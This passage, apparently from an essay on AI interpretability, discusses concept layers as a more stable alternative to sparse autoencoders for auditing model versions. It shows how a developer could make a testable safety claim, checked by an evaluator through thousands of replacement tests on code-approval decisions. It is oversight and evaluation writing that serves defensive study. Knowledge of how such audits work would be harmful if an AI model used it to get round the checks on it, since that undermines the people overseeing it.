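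Madsen and colleagues argue that such tools are also less stable, citing evidence that sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points find different features in the same model. With a fixed list of concepts, an auditor can ask the same questions about each new version of a model and compare the answers. The auditor would still have to check that each concept meant the same thing as before, since its meaning could change while its name stayed the same.

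A concept layer could also help a developer make safety claims that outsiders can test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators organise their work around verifying or falsifying such claims. Calling a model "interpretable" is too vague to test, but a developer with a concept layer could claim that replacing the unnamed part reverses fewer than one approval decision in a thousand. An evaluator could then run 3,000 replacement tests on realistic code changes. Finding no reversals would support the claim for changes of that kind, while a true reversal rate of 1% would produce about 30 reversals.
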